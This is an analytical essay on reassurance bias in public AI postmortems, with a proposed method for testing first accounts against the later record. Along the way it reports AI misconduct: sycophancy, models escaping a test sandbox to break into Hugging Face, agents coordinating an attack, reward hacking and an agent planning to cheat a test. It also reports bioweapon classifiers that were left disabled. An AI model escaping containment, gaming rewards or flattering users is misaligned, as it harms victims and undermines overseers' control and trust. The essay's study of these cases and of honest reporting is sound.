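# Reassurance bias in public postmortems of AI failures

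## What a public AI postmortem is

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 AI agents had found one another on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

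OpenAI's announcement is a postmortem, an organization's written account of what went wrong, why, and what it will change. AI companies now publish postmortems when a chatbot starts flattering its users, bugs degrade a model's answers, or a model under test reaches computers it should not have accessed. The later record is everything people learn afterwards, from any source, that bears on the account's claims. A revision is a difference between a first claim and the later record. It can make the organization look worse, better or about the same.

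Reassurance bias is a systematic tendency for first public accounts to make a failure look smaller, less telling or better repaired than the later record shows. People who write in the first days of an investigation will get some things wrong without meaning to mislead anyone, and OpenAI called its own July findings preliminary. A single account that turns out too mild is therefore weak evidence of bias. The bias, if it exists, is a pattern of revisions that repeatedly make failures look worse than first reported. A writer can produce it without lying, by choosing which true facts to put first or by publishing a favorable guess before anybody has checked it.

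### Where the form comes from

Software companies wrote postmortems for their own engineers long before anyone wrote one about a language model. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for the staff who keep its services running, defines a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. Google's teams write one after events such as data loss or a user-visible outage that passes a set threshold. Senior engineers check whether the draft assesses the impact completely and traces the root cause deeply enough. The team then shares it, typically with the rest of engineering.

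Google's postmortems are "blameless". In a comment under The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, claims to have coined the term. He explained the reasoning in a 2012 post for Etsy's engineering blog, which he later reposted as Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. An engineer who expects a reprimand has a reason to leave things out. Managers then know less about how the work really gets done, the conditions behind the error stay in place, and somebody else makes the same mistake. So Etsy asked engineers to describe what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and had assumed, and promised not to punish them for it.

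In return, Etsy wanted the "second story". In the first story of an accident, a careless person caused it and more care will prevent the next one. The second story treats the person's error as a result of weaknesses deeper in the organization, and explains why the action made sense to that person at the time. Engineers still had some responsibility, since Etsy expected the person who made the mistake to help design the remedy.

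Google traces the blameless approach to healthcare and aviation. But aviation accident reporting began with considerable secrecy, according to Rosa's *Federal Accident Investigations* (2018). In 1926 the US Congress gave the Department of Commerce the job of both investigating air crashes and promoting the industry. The department published a few full reports that identified the airline and the probable cause, but switched to tables of statistics after the industry complained. Officials argued that pilots would stop talking to investigators if their words became public. They also feared that lawsuits using the findings could ruin airlines and manufacturers.

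That arrangement failed after a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne. Under public pressure, investigators issued conflicting statements about the cause, then had to retract them after finding a mechanical defect in every aircraft of the type. In 1934 Congress required the department to publish a report on the probable cause of each fatal accident, and barred those reports from being used as evidence in court. Courts have since admitted factual findings but excluded the official view of the cause.

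Etsy and Google wrote postmortems for colleagues who might make the same mistake, while the aviation report went to the press, Congress and anyone who flew. Both kinds of report got people to be candid by removing a penalty. Etsy stopped punishing the engineer who made the mistake, and Congress barred the use of the report in lawsuits.

### What AI companies changed

Public postmortems of outages came before those of AI failures, and they already differed from internal ones. In *The Multiple Audiences and Purposes of Post-Incident Reviews* (2018), the firm Adaptive Capacity Labs described public versions as documents designed to build trust with outsiders. It suggested that readers who want real insight check whether the text gives the hypotheses that responders considered, especially the ones that led nowhere.

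Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021) goes further and names restoring confidence as the core purpose. Staff from public relations, legal or marketing often write, edit or approve the text. Companies very rarely link to their earlier incidents, because a repeat would undermine the assurance that they understand the problem. The firm considers all this reasonable for a business. Rootly's *Public vs. private incident postmortems*, a vendor's guide, likewise lists "clarity, reassurance, and accountability" as the priorities of a public version. Reassurance is therefore an openly stated aim of the kind of postmortem that AI companies inherited. This doesn't prove that public postmortems mislead, since a company can reassure people by being accurate.

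When the network company Cloudflare went down in November 2025, its chief executive explained the failure step by step, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *10 posts tagged "postmortem"*. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file, the file exceeded a limit in the software, and the software failed. AI companies have applied the postmortem to a new kind of failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its GPT-4o model so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI could not give a step-by-step cause. It gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Willison liked the post, and his own post of the same title (2025) compares it to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was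 "an AI personality bug".

The difference affects how well anyone can check such an account. An outage produces error pages, and engineers can usually reproduce its cause. With GPT-4o, the automated tests and user trials had looked good, and the only warning came from expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and that scientific understanding of how such factors produce bad behavior is still preliminary. A company therefore has more room to choose among explanations when it writes about a model's behavior than when it writes about an outage.

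Some failures fall in between. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had made its Claude models give worse answers. Users noticed the drop in quality, but the cause was ordinary engineering. Willison's excerpts from the postmortem include Anthropic's admission that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, and that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining many of the bad conversations.

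The readership has widened too. Customers read these accounts to decide whether to keep paying, and investors and technology analysts read them to judge the business. Lawyers and officials also read them. Hugging Face had reported the July 2026 intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said the case would probably raise questions about liability. After the GPT-4o affair, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's public statements with its observed actions for an audience that included policymakers and enforcers. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown, asking for "far more details" so that others could learn from the Hugging Face case. Plaintiffs' lawyers will read the same text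 that a company writes for specialists like Toner.

A public AI postmortem is also written by the company under scrutiny, so neither of the older incentives for candor applies. At Etsy, blamelessness protected engineers from their employer, which could check their accounts against its own records. When a company writes about itself, it holds the records an outside reader would need to check its account. The 1934 bar on court use covers the government's accident reports but not an AI company's blog post.

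In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" to accept responsibility for fixing a failure it shared with an outside testing firm, Irregular. But the post ends with a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, and every item favors Anthropic.

### The usual parts

Public AI postmortems tend to have five parts. They start with an admission, and the rest is close to Google's internal list. Anthropic's July 30 post has all five.

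| Part | What the organization states | Anthropic, July 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | That a failure occurred, often with an apology | Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations |
| Scale | How much went wrong, for how long, and for whom | Six test runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed |
| Cause | Why it happened | A misconfiguration left the internet open, while the prompt told Claude it had no access |
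| Fix | What the organization has already done | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, and reached two of the three victims |
| Promises | What it will do next | Wider monitoring, stricter checks on outside testing firms, publication of one transcript |

A root cause is the factor that a report names as the origin of a failure, as opposed to the factors that contributed to it. Ezell and colleagues, who borrow from aviation safety methods, prefer to describe a chain in which design choices make an agent prone to an error, circumstances such as a malicious web page trigger it, and the agent then misreads its situation or chooses badly. Picking one link as the root cause is partly a matter of judgment. A resolution claim is a statement that the organization has fixed or contained a failure, or made it unlikely to recur.

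Companies sometimes publish a postmortem in stages. OpenAI added updates above its original July 21 text on July 28 and 29, and gave a presentation at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, the same day that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the research group Redwood Research released their 91-page analysis. Aviation investigations use separate documents for such stages. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one, ideally within 12 months. When a company keeps adding to a single web page, readers have to work out which claims date from the first day.

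### Documents that resemble postmortems

In a rollback notice, a developer tells users that it has withdrawn a model or update and restored an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, is mostly a rollback notice. It announced the withdrawal, attributed the flattery to an excessive focus on short-term feedback and listed some planned improvements. It did not explain how the update had passed OpenAI's checks, and Willison called it "relatively thin".

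A developer publishes a system card with a major new model to describe the safety tests it ran before release. In a risk report, which Anthropic issues periodically, a developer assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place. Unlike a postmortem, neither document starts from a particular failure, but readers can use both to check a postmortem. If an earlier system card described a milder form of the same behavior, the company can hardly present the failure as a complete surprise.

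### Terms for training, testing and failure

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers adjust it in further rounds, called post-training. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes two steps. In the first, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward signal may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users gave it a thumbs-up. A model update is a new round of post-training on a model already in use. GPT-4o had gone through five major updates in about a year.

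Sometimes a model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes signs of it that the company saw in February while training a model named Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy, so rollbacks can also happen before the public has seen anything.

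A model by itself only produces output such as text. The harness, which some researchers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that lets it work as an agent by giving it instructions, tools and limits. The developer's standing instructions are called the system prompt. A fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest, for example, that a coding agent may fail to repair a bug because it never received all the error messages.

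Before acting, an agent usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Investigators rely heavily on this text. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that plainly wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. They also cite evidence that penalizing a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide the behavior, and Anthropic cautions that models do not always include everything they are thinking in their chain of thought. A postmortem that quotes a model's reasoning to explain what the model "believed" therefore relies on useful but imperfect evidence.

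A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with the usual safeguards switched off to reveal its full ability. A common format for cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret data, the flag. These tests should run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. OpenAI's sandbox had one narrow opening, an internal service for installing software packages, and the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. In Anthropic's case, the connection to the internet was open by mistake.

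An operational failure lies in the people, configuration or infrastructure around a model. An alignment failure lies in the model's own dispositions, such as pursuing a task by means its developer would reject. One incident can involve both, and companies do not always apply the labels consistently. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic at first judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but later revised that diagnosis. The label matters in practice because engineers can close an open network connection in an afternoon, while a disposition is present wherever the model is used, including in products that customers already have.

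## How to test a postmortem against what was learned later

Anthropic's change of diagnosis is only one revision. A test for reassurance bias needs many, collected under rules fixed in advance so that a researcher's hunch about the company doesn't affect the count. The simplest procedure is to list each claim in a postmortem, look up what people later learned about it, and count how many of the revisions were unfavorable to the company.

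### From a report to a tally

The first step is to split the postmortem into statements that could each be wrong independently. For example, an invented company whose AI assistant books appointments for medical clinics publishes a postmortem on March 5 that includes this sentence: "On March 3, for about two hours, a configuration error made our assistant send 200 patients' notes to the wrong clinics." The sentence makes five such statements, about the date, the duration, the number of patients, the kind of data and the cause. A sentence such as "we take privacy seriously" makes none, so it can be left out.

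The second step is to sort the claims by the usual parts of a postmortem: existence (the admission that a failure happened, including what kind it was), scale, cause and fix. This matters later because an honest writer is likely to make different mistakes about a number than about a cause.

The next step is to search for later evidence, such as a second report by the company, a regulator's findings, documents from a lawsuit, an outside researcher's data or a news story. These sources are not equally reliable. A plaintiff's allegation, for instance, should not count as a revision until a document or testimony supports it. The search should cover the same length of time after each postmortem, say 12 months, because people have had longer to find mistakes in older ones.

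The reviewer then marks each revision as worse, better or neutral for the company. A revision is worse if it would make a reader think the failure was larger, more revealing or less well repaired. Changing the 200 patients to 900 is worse, and changing the two hours to 40 minutes is better. Correcting the date by a day because of time zones is neutral, and the reviewer leaves neutral revisions out of the count.

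One column lists the claims that the later record confirmed, and another lists the claims about which nobody learned anything more. Without these columns, a report with ten mistakes among a hundred claims would look as bad as a report that made only ten claims and got them all wrong.

Suppose the full postmortem has 20 claims, and a year later the tally looks like this, with no neutral revisions:

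| Type of claim | Claims | Confirmed | Nothing more learned | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scale | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cause | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fix | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The later record changed 12 claims, and 10 of them moved for the worse.

### What ten out of twelve can prove

The standard tool for such a count is the sign test, which assumes that honest errors are equally likely to fall either way and so treats each revision as a coin toss. Twelve tosses can produce 4,096 equally likely sequences of "worse" and "better". Of these, 79 have at least ten "worse" (66 have exactly ten, 12 have eleven, and one has twelve), so the chance of ten or more is 79/4,096, or about 0.019. Researchers conventionally treat a probability below 0.05 as hard to attribute to chance, so the invented company looks biased.

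If honest early claims move for the worse three times in four, the chance that ten or more of the twelve do so is 66 × 0.75¹⁰ × 0.25² + 12 × 0.75¹¹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹², or about 0.39. An honest company would then get a tally at least this bad about two times in five. The verdict no longer holds even if honest claims move for the worse only 57 times in 100, because the chance is already above 0.05.

Suppose a biased company's revised claims move for the worse nine times in ten, compared with three times in four for the honest company. The probability that exactly ten out of twelve move for the worse is 0.23 for both companies, so this tally can't be used to tell them apart.

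Three in four may well be a fair assumption for counts of victims. Two days into an investigation, engineers have found some of the affected patients, and further searching will usually lengthen the list. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, treat the AI harm recorded in public databases as a hard lower bound, since the true total cannot be smaller. A company's first count of confirmed victims is a lower bound for the same reason.

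Estimates can have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues model uncertain totals with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that stops at zero and has a long tail toward large numbers. Suppose the clinic company's engineers have a middle estimate of 330 patients and are 95 percent sure that the number lies between about 80 and 1,300. The most likely figure on that curve is 200. If the company honestly publishes that figure, the true number will turn out higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with half the time if it publishes the middle estimate. Three in four is therefore fair to some honest companies and too generous to others, depending on which figure they publish.

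The later record is also skewed. Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers pursue cases that look worse than the company said, and hardly anybody investigates a company that overestimated the number of its victims. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on media reports. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, and they warn that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics. A failure with 58 reports has had far more chances for an embarrassing correction to emerge than a failure with one. A similar selection determines which failures get a postmortem at all. Richards and colleagues also cite critics who find that media reports generally lack technical detail, so the later record will often contain less about causes than about harm.

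The coin-toss calculation also wrongly treats the claims in one postmortem as independent. If the engineers misread a single log, the numbers of patients, clinics and hours may all be wrong as a result. Suppose the 12 revisions came from four underlying mistakes, all of which had made the failure look smaller. The chance of four coin tosses all landing that way is 1/16, or about 0.06. It is safer to collect many postmortems and count each one once, according to whether more of its claims were revised for the worse or for the better.

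A lopsided tally, then, is a reason to look harder but doesn't prove bias. Three further tests help to distinguish bias from haste: whether the company already knew the fact it left out, whether it stated its uncertainty, and whether its interpretations, as well as its counts, are skewed toward reassurance.

### What the company already knew

Haste cannot explain why a company left out something it knew. The clinic company's March 5 postmortem reported that the assistant had sent out 200 patients' notes. Suppose a regulator later finds that an engineer at the company had put the number at 900 on March 4. The company's defense that it was still counting would then be much weaker.

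An engineer's internal message can show that the company had a fact its postmortem left out, but not why the fact is missing. The message may never have reached whoever wrote the postmortem, or the company may have had a good reason for silence, such as a security hole it had not yet closed. Outsiders seldom see internal messages, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the company didn't have the fact.

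Accounting researchers face the same obstacle when they ask whether managers withhold bad news from investors. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) got around it by looking at share prices. If managers leak good news early, the price rises before the official announcement, which then moves it only a little. If they hold back bad news until it has piled up, the announcement moves the price more. Prices should therefore fall more on bad news than they rise on good news, and the study found that they did. It covered announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, an academic review of the study. The gap narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000 against giving important news to selected investors first. This would be expected if private leaks of good news had helped to cause the gap.

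This evidence is indirect and depends on investors pricing news sensibly, which *The Effect of News* questions. It also describes companies on average, so it cannot prove that any one of them is at fault. Onali's *Can we predict dividend cuts?* uses a simpler measure, the time between dividend announcements. In data on US companies from 1971 to 2014, cuts were more likely after longer gaps. The equivalent for postmortems is the time between a company learning of a failure and publishing its postmortem, which is easy to record when both dates are known.

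Data breaches are the closest comparison to AI failures, because the company often reveals later when it first learned of the attack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld only if the company clearly knew of it first, kept quiet for at least two days, and an outsider then discovered it. The two days allow time to assess and repair the damage. By this definition, companies withheld 47 attacks and disclosed 143 before outsiders found them or at the same time. Sony gave a similar reason for its short delay in disclosing a 2011 breach of 77 million accounts. Target took about three weeks to confirm a breach involving 40 million payment cards, and did so only after outsiders had revealed it.

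In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 3.56 percent for withheld attacks and 0.72 percent for disclosed ones. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks. They acknowledge that the larger figure may be inflated because investors were punishing the concealment rather than the damage. But two other measures, the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records, also indicated that the withheld attacks were more severe. Nobody can study the attacks that stayed secret, whatever method they use.

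People's actions sometimes show what they knew at the time. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading around attacks that companies had withheld, and less of it where state law clearly required managers to report an attack. People who trade on news before announcing it can hardly say that they were still finding out. Internal documents can be even more direct evidence. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, describe a company email about a drug study with the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the study's lead investigator. The email asked how to make an unfavorable comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

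### What the company admitted not knowing

If the clinic company writes "we have found 200 patients so far and expect to find more", and the number later rises to 900, it warned readers to expect an increase. "200 patients were affected" gives no such warning, so the two cases should count differently in the tally, even though the number rose by the same amount.

A range is better than a warning because anyone can check it against later figures. If companies say they are 90 percent sure of their ranges, about nine in ten later figures should fall inside them, and the rest should include some above and some below. If all the misses were above the ranges, that would suggest the ranges are biased toward reassurance.

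Stock phrases weaken this test because a sentence like "Our investigation is ongoing" is easy to write and fits any postmortem. It helps to check which claims are hedged. A company that writes that the error "may have affected" some patients, but states flatly that no financial data leaked, has expressed doubt only about the bad news. If the claim about financial data later proves false, a general caution at the top of the page does little to excuse it.

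Medical researchers already use missing uncertainty to measure the severity of spin, which Chiu and colleagues define as reporting practices that mislead readers into viewing results more favorably. Spin is "high" when the conclusions of a trial with a statistically nonsignificant main result express no uncertainty, call for no further trials, do not acknowledge the nonsignificance, or recommend the treatment anyway. Across the studies they reviewed, 30 percent of the abstracts of such trials (141 of 474) had a high level of spin in their conclusions, as did 22 percent of the main texts.

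It also matters who corrects the claim. *Once Is Not Enough* (Tang, Yao and Zarowin, 2015) examines 37,150 annual earnings forecasts that US companies issued for 1996 to 2011. Earlier research had found that managers' first forecasts for the year were too optimistic. Among companies that updated their forecast every quarter, most of that optimism disappeared. These companies raised their forecasts more often than they lowered them, and they released bad news sooner than companies that never updated. Researchers who look only at first forecasts can therefore misjudge a company's candor.

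A company that promises an update within a week and then raises its own figure from 200 to 900 has done what it should. But a simple tally of revisions would count this against it just as much as against a company that kept to 200 until the real number came out in court. The tally should therefore include the date of each revision and who made it.

### Whether the explanations lean too

Counts of a failure's scale grow because people keep searching, but more searching may change an explanation in either direction, showing that the company blamed itself too little or too much. If corrections to claims about cause and repair make the failure look worse as often as corrections to claims about scale do, haste is a less convincing excuse for the original errors.

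In the clinic example, dropping the scale claims leaves six revisions, five of which were worse. The chance of a fair coin landing heads at least five times in six flips is 7/64, or about 0.11. This result suggests reassurance bias, but a single postmortem will almost never contain enough explanations to establish it.

Readers can check the interpretation in a medical trial report against the numbers, because both appear in the same article. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues searched 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and found 72 whose main result was clearly nonsignificant, meaning that the trial had not shown the treatment to work better. Two readers then looked for spin, which is wording that played up the treatment's benefits or distracted from the result. They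 found it in the results section of 37.5 percent of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58.3 percent. In the main text, they found it in 29.2 percent of results sections, 43.1 percent of discussions and 50 percent of conclusions. Spin was thus more common where the writers had more room to interpret, and haste doesn't explain it, because they had their own data in front of them.

Rates of spin vary with the field and the definition. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57 percent of 93 abstracts, while *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials. Twenty of the myeloma trials used optimistic language about unfavorable results, and only three selectively omitted an outcome. A coder who checked only for false or missing facts would have overlooked most of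 that spin, and could make the same mistake with postmortems.

Such wording does influence readers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant main result. A randomly chosen half got a version rewritten to contain spin, and they rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other half did. Most of these readers had run or published trials, so expertise doesn't reliably protect against spin.

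Even so, explanations can lean toward reassurance without anyone intending it. Investigators tend to find the nearest cause first, such as a wrong setting, and only later the management decisions behind it, so an honest first explanation may also be too mild. Executives may sincerely believe the flattering version, which would still be reassurance bias. Researchers have studied this habit in companies' annual reports.

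A bias toward reassuring explanations would not show that money is the motive either. When Chiu and colleagues pooled seven analyses covering 1,110 studies, spin was about as common with industry funding as without it (the ratio was 1.08, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.34). The only factor associated with more spin in several studies was a disappointing main result. Academics with no product to sell also present bad results favorably. To show that AI companies favor reassuring explanations because they are companies, someone would have to compare their postmortems with those that universities or public agencies write about similar failures.

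### Two readers working blind

Every step of the method involves judgment, and the person applying it usually knows what happened later. If the failure has since become a scandal, almost any sentence in the first account will look evasive to them.

Spin researchers have partly addressed this problem. Chiu and colleagues found that several people had assessed the texts independently in 27 of the 34 studies where the question arose. Only two studies hid details such as the author, funder or journal from the assessors.

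Postmortems can be tested more strictly. One person lists the postmortem's claims before reading any later evidence, and another finds later facts on the same points. Two readers then receive each pair of statements in random order, without the company's name, and mark which one makes the company look worse. Since they don't know which statement came first, they cannot favor the theory that first accounts are too mild. Hiding this information won't work for the most famous cases, since anyone who follows AI would recognize the attack on Hugging Face from a single number. For those, the readers can at least work separately and publish how often they agreed.

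In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors before and after each one. They wrote the coding rules first, then had one language model apply them to everything and a second model recheck a sample. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Against a human coder, the first model reached a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents, and 0.89 on 100 passages from company filings that the human had labeled blind.

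The two models' agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but as low as 0.66 on which organization had deployed the system. Judging whether a new explanation is "worse" for a company is probably harder than either. Both models came from Anthropic, which was not a problem for that study, but a test of Anthropic's own postmortems would also need human readers or another developer's model.

When the readers disagree, it is best to run the tally separately on each reader's marks. Suppose the first reader finds that 10 of the clinic company's 12 revisions were worse and the second finds 7. If revisions were equally likely to be better or worse, the chance of at least 10 being worse would be 0.019, and the chance of at least 7 would be 0.39. The apparent bias therefore depends mostly on the first reader's judgment.

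## Admitting that something failed

A tally of claims can only cover published postmortems, and companies publish nothing about most AI failures. Publishing nothing is more reassuring than any postmortem, but the tally leaves it out. So it matters which failures companies write about publicly and what prompted them to do so.

### How few failures get an official account

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged some reports as containing a response, which they define as a public official statement from someone allegedly responsible for building or running the system. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents with at least one tagged report, and found that only five of the 163 tagged reports met the editors' definition.

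Many of the other 158 recorded how bystanders, victims or lawmakers reacted. In one case, involving AI-generated nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, the editors tagged letters from parents and news of proposed laws. Other reports quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or regulator, often by blaming somebody else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that customers could adjust it themselves.

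Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that tweeted racist messages within a day of its release, counted as an official response. So did a security company's "field incident report" about a robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping center. Both companies admitted what happened, which they could hardly have denied, and promised to learn from it, but Richards and colleagues found that neither disclosed what it had learned or would do differently.

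The count of five is probably too low. The database depends on volunteers, and no company appears to have submitted a response itself. A detailed post on an engineering blog would count only if somebody sent it in and an editor tagged it. The data also end in March 2025, before OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic published the postmortems discussed below.

Having an obvious company to blame doesn't seem to make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organization both built and ran the system make up 45 percent of the database, but only 33 percent of the incidents with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that who was harmed matters more. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay harmed users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organization.

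Before a company has to decide whether to respond to a failure, someone must notice it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. That record must then reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and count it as an incident under its own definition. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media will probably pass all six filters, but a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country probably won't, because no single victim can prove the pattern.

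Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure how many failures go unrecorded. They looked at how often in 2024 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who sought support, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database contained two such cases. The researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations, extrapolating from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. The estimate is rough, and one such conversation is much less serious than the suicides that reach the news. But even if the true number were a hundred times lower, the database would have missed almost all of them.

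Companies rarely report AI incidents in their filings to investors, who might be expected to hear more than the public does. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings and found that companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7 percent). In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing either.

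In 845 cases, a company had warned of the type of risk before a failure and kept the warning afterwards. The company left the passage unchanged in 45 percent of these cases and made only general edits in another 44 percent. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized. Someone who reads such a filing learns that a failure is possible but not that it has already occurred.

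The filings covered 67 percent of incidents in which a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because a harm spread across the public rarely gives anyone a claim against the company, and so rarely costs investors money. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But the study matched only types of risk, which is a lenient test. It also left out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

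### What prompts a company to disclose

Sometimes the victim or a competitor speaks first. Hugging Face did so as the victim in July 2026. Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after its competitor OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. The earliest incident it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office complains in the letter that Anthropic's reply gives no indication that the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. It is hard to prove that they wouldn't have, but Anthropic appears to have kept quiet from April to July because it didn't know about the incidents.

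Other failures harm no one outside the company and leave no trace an outsider could find. The public learns of them only if the company chooses to disclose them, as Anthropic did in its periodic risk report of August 14, 2026.

The most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, programs meant to block answers that would help someone build such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange without searching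 the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then used a Claude model to search everything the contractors had written during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that the company probably had other problems of this kind it didn't know about.

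The August report also corrected Anthropic's February risk report, which had listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections while the gap was still open. Anthropic now acknowledges that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and it has changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". In the tally, this is a revision for the worse that the company made itself. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in February, so the first rating looks like an honest mistake. The delay in disclosure is harder to attribute to ignorance, since Anthropic closed the gap in April and the public heard of it four months later.

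Anthropic took about as long to disclose a second failure on the same platforms. In April an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Claude models for unassigned work. For about two weeks the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and included it in the August report.

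*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reviews other failures in the same document. Anthropic had repeatedly let a model's chain of thought influence the reward during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. This affected 5.1 percent of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview. The company admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, and then found more. It had also trained several generations of models on transcripts of AI systems pretending to be aligned, because nobody had noticed that the filters meant to exclude those transcripts were misconfigured.

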